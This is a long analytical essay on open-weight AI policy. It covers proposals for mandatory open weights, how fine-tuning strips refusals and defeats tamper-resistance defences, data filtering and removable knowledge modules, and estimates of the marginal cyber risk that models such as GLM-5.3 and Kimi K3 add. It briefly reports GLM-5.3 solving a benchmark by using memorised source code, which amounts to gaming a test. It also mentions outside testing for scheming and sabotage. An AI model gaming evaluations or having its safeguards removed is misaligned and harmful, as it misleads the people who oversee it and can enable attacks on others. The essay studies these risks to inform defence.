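Some supporters want open weights to be mandatory. In *An open letter to Dario*, Jake Gold (2026), an infrastructure engineer, asked Dario Amodei to call for a law requiring companies to open the weights of any model they offer to the public, from the day of its release. Models used only internally or for research would be exempt. Most advocates of openness want AI to spread faster, but Gold wanted to slow the development of the most advanced models, and argued that the regulations Amodei preferred would protect the leading companies, because those companies would help write the rules and could most easily afford to comply.

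The law would probably slow development somewhat. Competitors could host each new model without paying for its training, so investors would have less reason to fund the next one. The law would also prevent a dominant company from keeping customers by controlling the only copy of a model.

But the law would also end staged release for every public model, because developers would have to start by publishing the weights, which can't be undone. If Anthropic had published the weights of Claude Fable 5, for example, then as soon as somebody removed the model's safeguards, everyone would have had the hacking abilities that Anthropic was reserving for vetted users of Mythos 5.

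The exemption for internal models is an obvious way around the rule, which Gold thought no one could game or dodge. A company could keep its best model for its own use and offer the public a weaker one. It might also sell access only to selected businesses and argue that this was not an offer to the public. Either way, the strongest models would reach fewer people than they do now. In his essay, Zuckerberg says the most dangerous scenario for the balance of power is one where leading labs train powerful models and keep them for themselves, and Gold's law would give labs a new reason to do so.

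## Whether safeguards last once the weights are public

The case for keeping models hosted assumes that anyone who downloads the weights can eventually unlock all of the model's abilities, even if its developer trained it to refuse some requests. If a developer could publish a capable model that lacked the dangerous abilities, the main objection to open weights would weaken, and companies that release in stages would have less reason to stop before releasing the weights. If no developer can do this, training a published model to refuse harmful requests offers little protection against someone determined to misuse it.

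### Refusing and not knowing

A model may decline to help make a weapon because it has learned to refuse, or be unable to help because it never learned how. A chat user may not be able to tell which, but the difference matters a great deal once that user has the weights.

EleutherAI's blog post on the *Deep Ignorance* study describes refusal training and input filters as suppressing knowledge that the model still has. EleutherAI thinks these safeguards can plausibly work only when people use the model through an interface that the developer monitors. People who run their own copy can leave out the filters and remove the refusals. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models and could make every one comply with harmful requests while keeping most of its general ability. A business can also weaken refusals by accident when it fine-tunes a model on harmless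 material.

Tests that only send requests to a model reveal little about what a downloaded copy might do. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model refused most openly malicious hacking requests, even when the testers used publicly known tricks. It never refused on ten tasks that involved building working attacks without stated bad intent. CAISI described its results as a lower bound on misuse because it had tested only prompting.

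### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make the model as dangerous as possible. Developers of earlier open-weight models had reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) objected in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that a determined attacker would alter the model first.

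OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker with strong technical skills, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to train a model like gpt-oss from scratch. Playing this role, they made a version of gpt-oss that almost never refused requests, then trained versions to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They left out AI self-improvement, the third danger that OpenAI tracks, because gpt-oss was not close to a worrying level there. OpenAI kept the altered versions private.

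According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the tests had to determine whether an attacker could bring the model up to "High" capability and whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. In biology, "High" means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. For comparison, Wallace and colleagues used OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged to be below High, and the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

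In biology, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on a test of tacit laboratory knowledge and scored lower on OpenAI's three other tests. It remained worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. On tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average and roughly three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. It improved on the original gpt-oss mostly because it no longer refused requests and was better at using a web browser.

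The extra training barely helped with hacking. Scores on professional-level security puzzles rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and on simulated computer networks every model, including o3, scored zero unless it received hints. Most of the model's failures came from poor time management, trouble with tools and abandoning promising approaches too soon, rather than from gaps in security knowledge.

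OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High capability in either domain, even after this treatment. Wallace and colleagues write that the findings contributed to the decision to release the weights, although they thought the release might add slightly to the biological capability already available from other open-weight models.

This is a much better test for an open-weight release than a count of refusals, but it is still one team's attempt at one time. The team had fairly little training data, used simple tools, and did not train the model on the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out. Attackers can keep using the same weights as their data and tools improve. The result was also reassuring partly because the model was too weak to do much harm. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open-weight models might eventually reach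 High capability, and that developers would then need new ways to release them safely.

Few developers seem to have followed OpenAI's example. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) wrote that they knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such fine-tuning tests before release. They worry that without common tests of this kind, developers have an incentive to add superficial safeguards that look good in ordinary evaluations.

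### Training models to resist tampering

Some defences leave dangerous knowledge in the model but try to make it hard to extract. For example, a developer can simulate an attacker's fine-tuning during training and adjust the weights so that this fine-tuning achieves less. Researchers often measure such a defence by how many steps of fine-tuning it withstands. A step is one small update to the weights after the model processes a batch of examples.

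According to Casper and colleagues, inventors of defences against hostile fine-tuning often reported that their models withstood thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. When other researchers tested the defences, the best lasted only several hundred steps. Inventors tend to test a defence against the attacks it was built for, but a real attacker can change the data, the settings or the whole approach.

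TAR, one of the best-known methods, can also reduce a model's general ability. Hossain and colleagues tested a model that TAR's inventors had published. After tampering, its worst-case harmfulness was 0.12 lower than the undefended model's, on a scale from 0 to 1. But even before tampering, it scored only about 18% on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, compared with 45% for the undefended model, partly because it had become worse at following the answer format. When Hossain and colleagues applied TAR to three models themselves, average harmfulness after malicious tampering fell from 0.85 to 0.79 on one and did not improve on the other two.

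The number of steps may not be a very useful measure. Casper and colleagues point out that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. A defence that lasts ten times longer might therefore add only a few hundred dollars to an attacker's costs.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of training

The second line of defence is to keep the model from learning the dangerous material. An attacker then has to supply the missing knowledge, which is harder than uncovering knowledge the model already has.

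In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. Their filters targeted biology that is relevant to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. A program flagged any document that contained at least two terms such as "pathogen". The strictest filter dropped every flagged document, about 8.4% of the documents in the main training phase. A gentler filter, used in a shorter final phase, passed flagged documents to a small classifier and kept those classified as safe. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

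The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general knowledge, but no better than chance on a version of the biology test that hid the possible answers. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach them the missing material by fine-tuning them for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with defences added afterwards. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly undid the added defences but did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge.

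This result is probably the best evidence that a safeguard can last after a model's weights are published. The attack still took little computing, about 17 hours per run on two high-end processors. Good training data may be harder to get. The benign biology and cybersecurity material that researchers use as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge cost more than $200,000 to produce, and dangerous material would probably require rarer expertise. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much dangerous material an attacker would need.

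The models were also small and weak by current standards, and the tests used multiple-choice questions rather than laboratory work. The filters removed many harmless documents as well. An attempt to go further by teaching models false biology failed, and often raised their scores on the biology test.

OpenAI had less encouraging results when it filtered gpt-oss's training data for hazardous biology and roughly halved the text from several biology-related datasets. After Wallace and colleagues removed the refusals from gpt-oss and o4-mini, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a similarly capable OpenAI model whose biology data had not been reduced in this way. But gpt-oss could still learn from the half that remained, so this doesn't refute the results of the stricter filter. Larger models may also learn more from the few dangerous documents that a filter misses, though Casper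 and colleagues say this is still unclear.

Outsiders can't easily settle the question because developers rarely disclose how much they filter. In Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, who had the original idea for *Deep Ignorance*, said public research of this kind is rare because it is expensive. She thought companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic could afford it but avoided revealing details of their training because of competition and copyright concerns.

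### When the user supplies the knowledge

A model trained on filtered data can still use the removed information if someone supplies it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions, each based on the abstract of a scientific paper, and the filtered models did well when they received the abstract along with the question. Circuit breaking, a defence that disrupts a model's processing of chosen topics, prevented this, but no defence worked when the testers combined fine-tuning with supplied text.

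The company that hosts a model can decide which search tools and databases it may use, but someone who runs a downloaded model can connect it to any tool or textbook. O'Brien and colleagues reply that the model may add little if people can find the same information with a search engine. That argument is reasonable for simple facts but less convincing for a long project, where the hard part is knowing what to look for, judging conflicting sources and noticing what has gone wrong.

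A model that never learned a subject may also be worse at searching for information about it. Human experts search their own field better than novices do, and Casper and colleagues suspect the same is true of models, but they knew of no direct test on large models. Until someone runs that test, we can say only that filtering makes a published model less useful to an attacker by an unknown amount.

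### Modules that a developer can remove

Filtering also takes the knowledge away from people with good uses for it, such as vaccine researchers. A developer could train one model with virology for vetted laboratories and another without it for the public, but training a leading model twice is extremely expensive. In his July 2026 reply for Anthropic, Dario Amodei named work on modular training by Anthropic and the research company AE Studio as a possible solution.

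*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called GRAM, which adds small groups of artificial neurons, called modules, to each layer of a model, with one set of modules for each sensitive subject. Ordinary text trains the model's shared core. When the training program reaches a text labelled as virology, it always updates the virology module but updates the core only some of the time (about half in the main experiment). Much of the specialised knowledge therefore collects in the module. The developer can delete the module before publishing the weights, or keep it for trusted users.

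The main experiment used models with 800 million parameters and four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. One training run produced a model with 16 configurations, since each of the four modules, one per subject, can be on or off. Deleting a module worked about as well as filtering its subject out of the training data. Roland and colleagues also trained models of seven sizes, up to 5 billion parameters, and found that the gap between models with and without a module grew with model size.

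The study measured ability with a "compute ratio", the share of an ordinary model's training compute needed to match the modular model's error in predicting text on a subject. A ratio of 1 means the two models predict equally well, and a lower ratio means the modular model predicts worse. When half of the training text had no labels, GRAM kept the ratio for removed subjects down to 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering. Filtering treats an unlabelled virology paper as ordinary text, while in GRAM a module that has begun to specialise in virology seems to absorb much of what the model learns from such papers.

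Part of the 0.60 ratio for a removed subject reflects general language skill, which helps to predict any text, so the measure doesn't show whether the model could still give dangerous help. Roland and colleagues also tried to restore each subject with only about half a million tokens, roughly one six-hundredth of what O'Brien and colleagues used, and they expect a larger attempt to bring back part of the ability. They don't know how the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant would affect the separation. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says the company has not used GRAM in any production model and is not sure it ever will.

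GRAM requires training a model from scratch. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes REX, a method from Shanghai AI Laboratory for existing mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many small sub-networks called experts. REX adds new experts, moves hazardous knowledge into them through further training, and then removes them. On a 35-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5, REX lowered the score on a biology test by 48.4 percentage points and changed the score on a general test by less than 3 points.

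Jin and colleagues then gave the model another 250 million tokens of ordinary training. Its biology score rose from 32.4% to 42.8%, while the best competing method went from 44.1% to 78.3%, close to the original model's 83.2%. But REX's developers do this training with the removable experts attached, then remove them before release. Fine-tuning the public version may weaken the safeguard more, because those experts are no longer there to absorb the knowledge.

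| Method | Model size (parameters) | When the separation happens | Further training in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering (O'Brien and colleagues) | 6.9 billion | Before training | About 300 million tokens on the missing subject |
| GRAM (Roland and colleagues) | Up to 5 billion | During training | About 0.5 million tokens on the missing subject |
| REX (Jin and colleagues) | 35 billion | After training | 250 million tokens of ordinary text |

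All of these models are tiny beside Kimi K3.

### Why biology is easier to separate than hacking

Filtering seems to work best on precise facts that appear in relatively few documents. Much of the knowledge needed to build a biological weapon is like this, and a model can write good software without it. O'Brien and colleagues contrast this knowledge with tendencies, such as a willingness to insult people or comply with harmful requests. A model can insult people without knowing any rare facts, which may be why filtering out toxic text has not produced similarly durable safeguards.

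Hacking depends more on general skill. To attack a program, a model has to read code, guess where it might fail, try something, understand the error message and try again. A model that repairs software does much the same. The failures of gpt-oss in OpenAI's security tests came mostly from a lack of general competence, so fixing them to make a better programming assistant would probably also make the model better at hacking. Z.ai greatly improved GLM-5.3's hacking through later training alone, so filtering the base model's training text would probably not have prevented the improvement.

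GRAM and REX reduced what models knew about cybersecurity, but the tests measured how well a model predicted papers on the subject or answered multiple-choice questions, not whether it could break into a computer. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit abilities as closely intertwined as attack and defence in cybersecurity. Anthropic accepts that some abilities may be impossible to separate cleanly with any method.

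The most promising safeguards therefore address only part of the current dispute. They could help with biology, where Amodei fears that building defences would take years. But concerns about hacking led to Z.ai's delay and Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos Preview, and nobody has yet shown how to publish a model that is excellent at programming but bad at hacking.

### What removable safeguards can still do

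Refusals can stop some people even if experts can remove these safeguards. Many users run a model unaltered or use an app that somebody else has built on it. A person who acts on impulse may also give up after a refusal. How much harm this prevents depends on how much such people would otherwise cause.

Defences against tampering can work when the tampering is weak. Hossain and colleagues adjusted two defences to suit each model and then tried a much milder attack than usual. On one model, the harmfulness score after this attack was 0.56 without the defence and 0.07 with it. After the full-strength attack, every defended model still scored at least 0.82. A safeguard like this could protect a company that unknowingly fine-tunes on a few bad examples, but it would not stop someone determined to remove it.

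The size of the largest models is a further obstacle to misuse. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Concordia AI wrote with Z.ai, argues that few people have the computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune such models, so the risk of misuse lies mainly with well-resourced groups. It also notes that one altered copy can spread to many users. Someone who downloads that copy needs a computer that can run it, but not the skill to make it. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight language models to disable their safeguards.

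A claim that a safeguard "works" is incomplete unless it describes the attacker. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) argues that developers should describe the attacker before they test a model, including the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the subject, money and time. OpenAI did much of this for gpt-oss. Testing only against a curious amateur gives a developer little evidence about what a funded group could do. Tse and colleagues conclude that dangerous capability should count as a warning at a lower level for developers of open-weight models than for developers of hosted models.

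## How much risk one more open model adds

A developer who publishes a model's weights has to assume that some people will use all of its capabilities, including harmful ones, because nobody can reliably keep safeguards in place after the weights are downloaded. But those people may already be able to do the same harm with another model or without AI. The marginal risk of a release is the expected harm if the developer publishes the weights minus the expected harm if it doesn't.

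Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals attempt 1,000 break-ins a year, that 5% succeed, and that each success costs the victim $1 million. The expected harm is $50 million a year. If a new open-weight model raises the success rate to 6%, the expected harm rises to $60 million, so the model's marginal risk is $10 million a year. The marginal risk is the same even if the criminals use the new model for every attack, because most of the successful attacks would have succeeded without it. If another company will publish an equally useful model three months later regardless of what the first developer does, the release adds only about $2.5 million of expected harm in total.

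The added risk depends on what counts as a substitute, another model or tool that gives the same person roughly the same ability. A criminal who can't pass Anthropic's vetting can't use Claude Mythos 5 as a substitute, and a public hosted model is a poor one if its filters work. For someone the hosted services would ban, the best substitute is often an older open-weight model.

### Six steps for estimating it

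Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, divided the estimate into six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
2. Estimate how much of this harm happens without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm, compared with closed models and older technology.
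5. Ask how easily defenders could adapt to the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They applied the steps to two threats. For automated searches for software flaws, they thought open models added little risk at the time, partly because defenders could use AI too. For fake sexual images of real people, they found a considerable marginal risk and few promising defences. They also concluded that existing research was too limited to show how much risk open models added for several kinds of misuse.

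The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) used the same idea in its July 2024 report *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, which President Biden had requested in an executive order. NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions later. It recommended that the government collect evidence, evaluate it, and act if the risks grew.

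American policy then moved towards openness. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and the administration's AI Action Plan that July encouraged open-weight models. The evidence also got much better. By the summer of 2026, British and American government institutes were testing leading open-weight models within weeks of launch, roughly the monitoring that NTIA had wanted.

### Four to seven months behind

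*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AISI in July 2026, found that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI had previously measured a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

One of AISI's two kinds of test is a set of 70 short tasks covering skills such as finding security flaws, attacking websites and breaking codes. The easiest tasks are suited to a technical person with little security knowledge, and the eight hardest require ten or more years of experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were both four months older. V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was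 five months older.

The other tests simulate attacks on whole networks. In one called "The Last Ones", a model starts with access to a corporate network of about 20 machines and has to complete 32 steps in sequence, which AISI estimates would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. Overall it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier of hacking ability, so the headline range makes V4-Pro look a little better than it is. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. A model may also stall because it loses track of a long plan, rather than because it lacks a hacking skill.

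The open-weight models were much cheaper to use. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On short tasks that Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro both always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost $0.28. Someone with $1,000 could attempt 80 such tasks with Opus 4.5 or about 3,500 with V4-Pro. AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so its real costs may have differed.

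AISI's simulated networks have no defenders, no security software and no penalty for setting off alarms. On the other hand, AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. It also warned that its results could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large jump in hacking ability it had seen in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April.

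### The American assessment of GLM-5.2

CAISI, the American institute, also rated GLM-5.2 equal to Opus 4.6 in hacking ability. It combined several tests into one score, using a method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. Each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten, so a model 400 points above a task's difficulty has odds of 10 to 1, or about a 91% chance.

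The individual results show how far the gap depends on the test. All figures are percentages from CAISI.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (building attacks) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive (security puzzles) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

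GLM-5.2 scores almost as well as the other three models on the science questions, because all four answer nearly everything correctly. It scores far below them on PortBench, a software test that CAISI built and keeps private. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than even Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Developers can't train for a test they have never seen, so CAISI's result is probably the better guide to the model's coding ability.

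CAISI switched off the American models' outer safeguards, such as filters, to measure their maximum abilities. That is the right way to compare abilities, but it doesn't show what a criminal could get from each model. The public version of Opus 4.8 has its filters on, while anyone who downloads GLM-5.2 can run it without any. GLM-5.2 may therefore have added more risk than its place in the ranking suggests, if risk is measured by what a banned user can obtain.

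### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

To estimate the marginal risk of a new open-weight model, it is often more useful to compare it with the previous best open-weight model than with the closed frontier. UK AISI and CAISI made this comparison in their joint test of Kimi K3. On ExploitBench, which uses 41 flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser, K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome, while the leading American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

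K3 also got further than GLM-5.2 on The Last Ones, averaging 17 steps against 11, and it completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. The strongest closed models completed it six or seven times. The institutes called their results preliminary, because K3's hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run, and they based its overall hacking score on ExploitBench alone. ExploitBench scores also depend on the test setup. CAISI had scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% earlier in the month, three points lower than in the joint test. K3's lead over GLM-5.2 is probably real, but the eight-point figure is only approximate.

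GLM-5.3, which Z.ai held back for about two weeks because of its hacking skills, was a larger step. When Fasano and colleagues tested it at Anthropic, it built complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, almost as many as Mythos Preview's 56, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). On a separate Anthropic test, it took full control of a program's execution in 4 of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 did so in none.

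In another experiment, a researcher gave the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash public information about two known flaws, one of them in Chrome. The model combined the flaws into a working attack, which took eight hours of computing and 20 minutes of human attention and cost $20.40. An attack on known flaws works only against people who haven't installed the fixes. But in another session, researchers used GLM-5.3 to find previously unknown flaws in a browser and build an attack that could read files on the computer of anyone who visited a malicious page. That took about a day, with less than an hour of human attention.

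Testers other than Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, also found a large improvement. CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far and estimated that it was about four months behind the American frontier. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that the model's ability to develop attack code was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). In tests by the security company Irregular, it completed three of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once, the company's best result for an open-weight model.

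Another of Irregular's tests gives a reason to be careful with high scores. Irregular planted flaws in well-known open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Memorised code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). A model that has memorised the original program can find a planted flaw by comparing the two versions, but this doesn't help it find flaws that were already in the original. Irregular has seen closed models do this too, so the problem may distort estimates of all these models' abilities more than it distorts their ranking.

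### Why the estimates of the lag differ

Other groups have measured the gap with their own sets of tests. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a hacking index from the research group Epoch AI, which also tracks general ability. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* describes a study by Lyptus Research.

| Source | Open-weight model | Tests | Lag in months |
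|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks | Almost 7 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Combined hacking score | 4 |
| CAISI, in Kumari | GLM-5.3 | Combined hacking score | About 4 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking index | 6 to 7 |
| Lyptus, in The Decoder | Earlier open models | 291 tasks | 5.7 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General ability | 6 |
| Epoch AI | Best models since January 2026 | General ability | 4 on average |

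Much of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of tests. AISI got two different answers for GLM-5.2 because the model is better at short tasks than at long ones. The amount of computing allowed also matters. Lyptus found that GPT-5.3 Codex could handle tasks that would take a human 3.1 hours when it could use two million tokens, and 10.5 hours when it could use ten million.

The choice of closed models also affects the measured lag. CAISI compared GLM-5.3 with a frontier that included models available only to vetted users. Leaving those out could only shorten the lag, since the remaining models can't have reached any given score earlier. Luck can make the lag look longer in estimates that measure the time between the first closed model and the first open one to pass a given score. *How far behind are open models?* points out that the first model to pass often had a lucky result,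 and that testers usually run more closed models, which gives closed models more chances to be lucky.

A lag in months is also a poor measure of the difference in ability unless one knows how fast the best models are improving. Lyptus found that the length of hacking tasks models could handle had doubled about every 5.7 months since 2024. At that pace, a model 5.7 months behind can handle tasks half as long as the best models can. If the doubling time fell to three months, a model with the same lag could handle tasks only about a quarter as long.

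### One threat, worked through

Suppose a criminal gang with one competent hacker has bought a stolen password for a small company's network, and wants to copy the customer records and demand a ransom. How much did the publication of Kimi K3's weights in July 2026 add to this threat?

Gangs like this already operated without AI and could download GLM-5.2, so the risk added by another open model is what it lets them do beyond that. The existing defences are backups, software updates and someone who responds to security alerts. A bank has all of these, while a small company may have none.

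The best evidence of added risk is the result on The Last Ones, which also starts from access to a network. K3 averaged six more steps than GLM-5.2 and completed the attack in one attempt out of ten. If its true success rate is 10%, and the gang attacks ten equally weak companies, the chance of at least one complete success is about 65%. But that result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The institutes also tested the models working alone. If the gang's hacker takes over whenever the model gets stuck, GLM-5.2 may already have been nearly as useful as K3. Estimating the marginal risk would require comparing criminals using K3 with similar criminals using GLM-5.2, and nobody has published such a comparison.

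The company could use K3 to look for weaknesses in its network first, though it would need someone to run the model and make the repairs. The estimate also assumes that the gang can rent enough hardware to run K3, that filters would stop it from using hosted models instead, and that nobody notices the attack. On this evidence, K3 probably added some risk for poorly defended companies and little for well-defended ones, but any dollar figure would be a guess.

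Assessing threats one at a time can also miss part of the risk. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that no single task holds back most of the criminal economy, but that private AI agents could help with many tasks at once. One hacker might supervise several agents that break into networks, keep their access and spread further. An assessment that finds a small improvement in each task could underestimate the combined effect for a gang that gets all of them.

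### How Thinking Machines assessed Inkling

Thinking Machines Lab judged Inkling and Inkling-Small mainly by how much risk they added beyond existing open-weight models. Its founder, Mira Murati, was at OpenAI when it withheld GPT-2, as Axios noted in *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) at Inkling's launch in July.

The company's own tests covered weapons and hacking, other harmful requests, and harmful prompts in text, images and audio across 17 languages. It paired each prompt in the last group with a similar-looking harmless one, which also shows whether a model refuses too much. The company gave four outside organisations early access. FAR.AI tested for help with weapons and hacking, Apollo Research for scheming and sabotage, Scale AI for general misuse, and Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users. The company also fine-tuned the models to see how dangerous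 someone else could make them, much as OpenAI had done with gpt-oss.

Besides comparing Inkling with existing models, Thinking Machines considered whether its ability to handle images and audio, or the ease of customising it, would make harmful abilities easier to use. This is sensible, because a model that only matches existing ones can still add risk by bringing their abilities to more people.

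The company found that its internal results were in line with those of other open-weight models. Its conclusion that the release added little risk is plausible for a model in the middle of the field. But similar results suggest only that the new model is not much more dangerous than the others. If the existing models are already dangerous, a new one that matches them on every test can be dangerous too.

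### When small increases add up

The models that Inkling had to match in July 2026 were more capable than those of a year earlier, and the models used for the same comparison in 2027 will be more capable still. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* objects that judging each release this way rests on "a moving target", and that developers do so under their own rules without outside oversight.

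If each of ten releases raises the risk of some harm by 3% over the level just before it, every developer can truthfully report a small increase. After the tenth release, however, the risk is about 34% above its original level (1.03^10 ≈ 1.34), even though nobody decided that an increase of that size was acceptable.

The calculation assumes that each release adds something new. Ten models with the same abilities, costs and ease of use would add little after the first. Recent releases fit the assumption. Within eleven weeks in the summer of 2026, the best ExploitBench score among open-weight models more than doubled, rising with Kimi K3 and again with GLM-5.3. Defences may improve between releases. If they cut the risk by 2% after each release, the increase after ten releases is about 10% instead of 34%.

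One reply is to keep the baseline fixed. If every developer had to compare its model with the world of, say, 1 January 2026, the tenth would have to report the full 34%, and a government could then see that the releases together had become a problem. But withholding the tenth model would prevent only about 4 of those 34 percentage points, because its developer can't undo the first nine releases. A fixed baseline is therefore better for judging a policy than for judging a single release.

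Another reply is to set an absolute ceiling on total risk and block any release that would exceed it, however small its own contribution. In the example, a ceiling of 20% would allow the first six releases, for a total of 19%, and block the seventh. The seventh developer could fairly complain that its model is no worse than the others. Developers would also have a reason to hurry, since early releases would use up the allowance. And nobody can measure total risk precisely enough to enforce such a limit.

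In practice, ceilings usually apply to a model's capabilities. When OpenAI assessed gpt-oss, it combined such a ceiling, its "High" capability level, with a marginal test. Some proposals from 2026 set requirements in tiers. Dario Amodei's testing plan exempts less capable models, and the framework Concordia AI wrote with Z.ai sets lower warning levels for open-weight models than for hosted ones. Tiers like these avoid subjecting a small university model to tests meant for GLM-5.3. They also make the result depend less on what competitors have already published, provided nobody raises the thresholds whenever a competitor passes one.

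### The first model past a threshold

The first open-weight model to gain a dangerous ability has no close substitute among the models that anyone can download. Before GLM-5.3, neither GLM-5.2 nor Kimi K3 had run code of its choice on the target in the institutes' ExploitBench tests. GLM-5.3 built complete attacks in about one attempt in eight, although Anthropic ran that test separately and the settings may have differed. A company that publishes a similar model today can point out that criminals already have GLM-5.3, which Z.ai could not do when it released the model. That release lowered the marginal risk of every similar model that followed, but it did not reduce the total risk.

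For this reason, the first release past a threshold should require much stronger evidence than the tenth. A single developer may be right that its release adds only a month of harm because a competitor would have published a similar model a month later. But if five companies have similar models and each expects another to publish soon, all five can use the same reasoning. Each release then seems to add almost no harm, even though the harm would not have begun if all five had waited.

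Publishing the tenth open model with a dangerous ability can be riskier than publishing the first. Suppose the first needs 64 specialised processors and the tenth runs on a laptop. Both would get the same score on a test of that ability, but far more people could use the tenth.

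## Whether holding a model back delays attackers or defenders

A developer that withholds a model delays only the people who can't get the same abilities elsewhere. The delay protects everyone else if most of those people are criminals, but it leaves defenders worse off if they are mostly hospital technicians and volunteer programmers, while skilled hackers already have a substitute. Scientists face the same problem when they publish research that others could misuse, and *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out the facts that determine which side gains.

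### What decides who gains from publication

How much publication helps attackers depends on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. An intelligence service that can train its own model gains little from a download, and a petty thief who can't run one gains nothing. Publication makes the most difference to people between these extremes, in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone" of capability. Published weights are most useful to people who have the skill to run a model but not the money to train one, including many small security firms and many criminal gangs.

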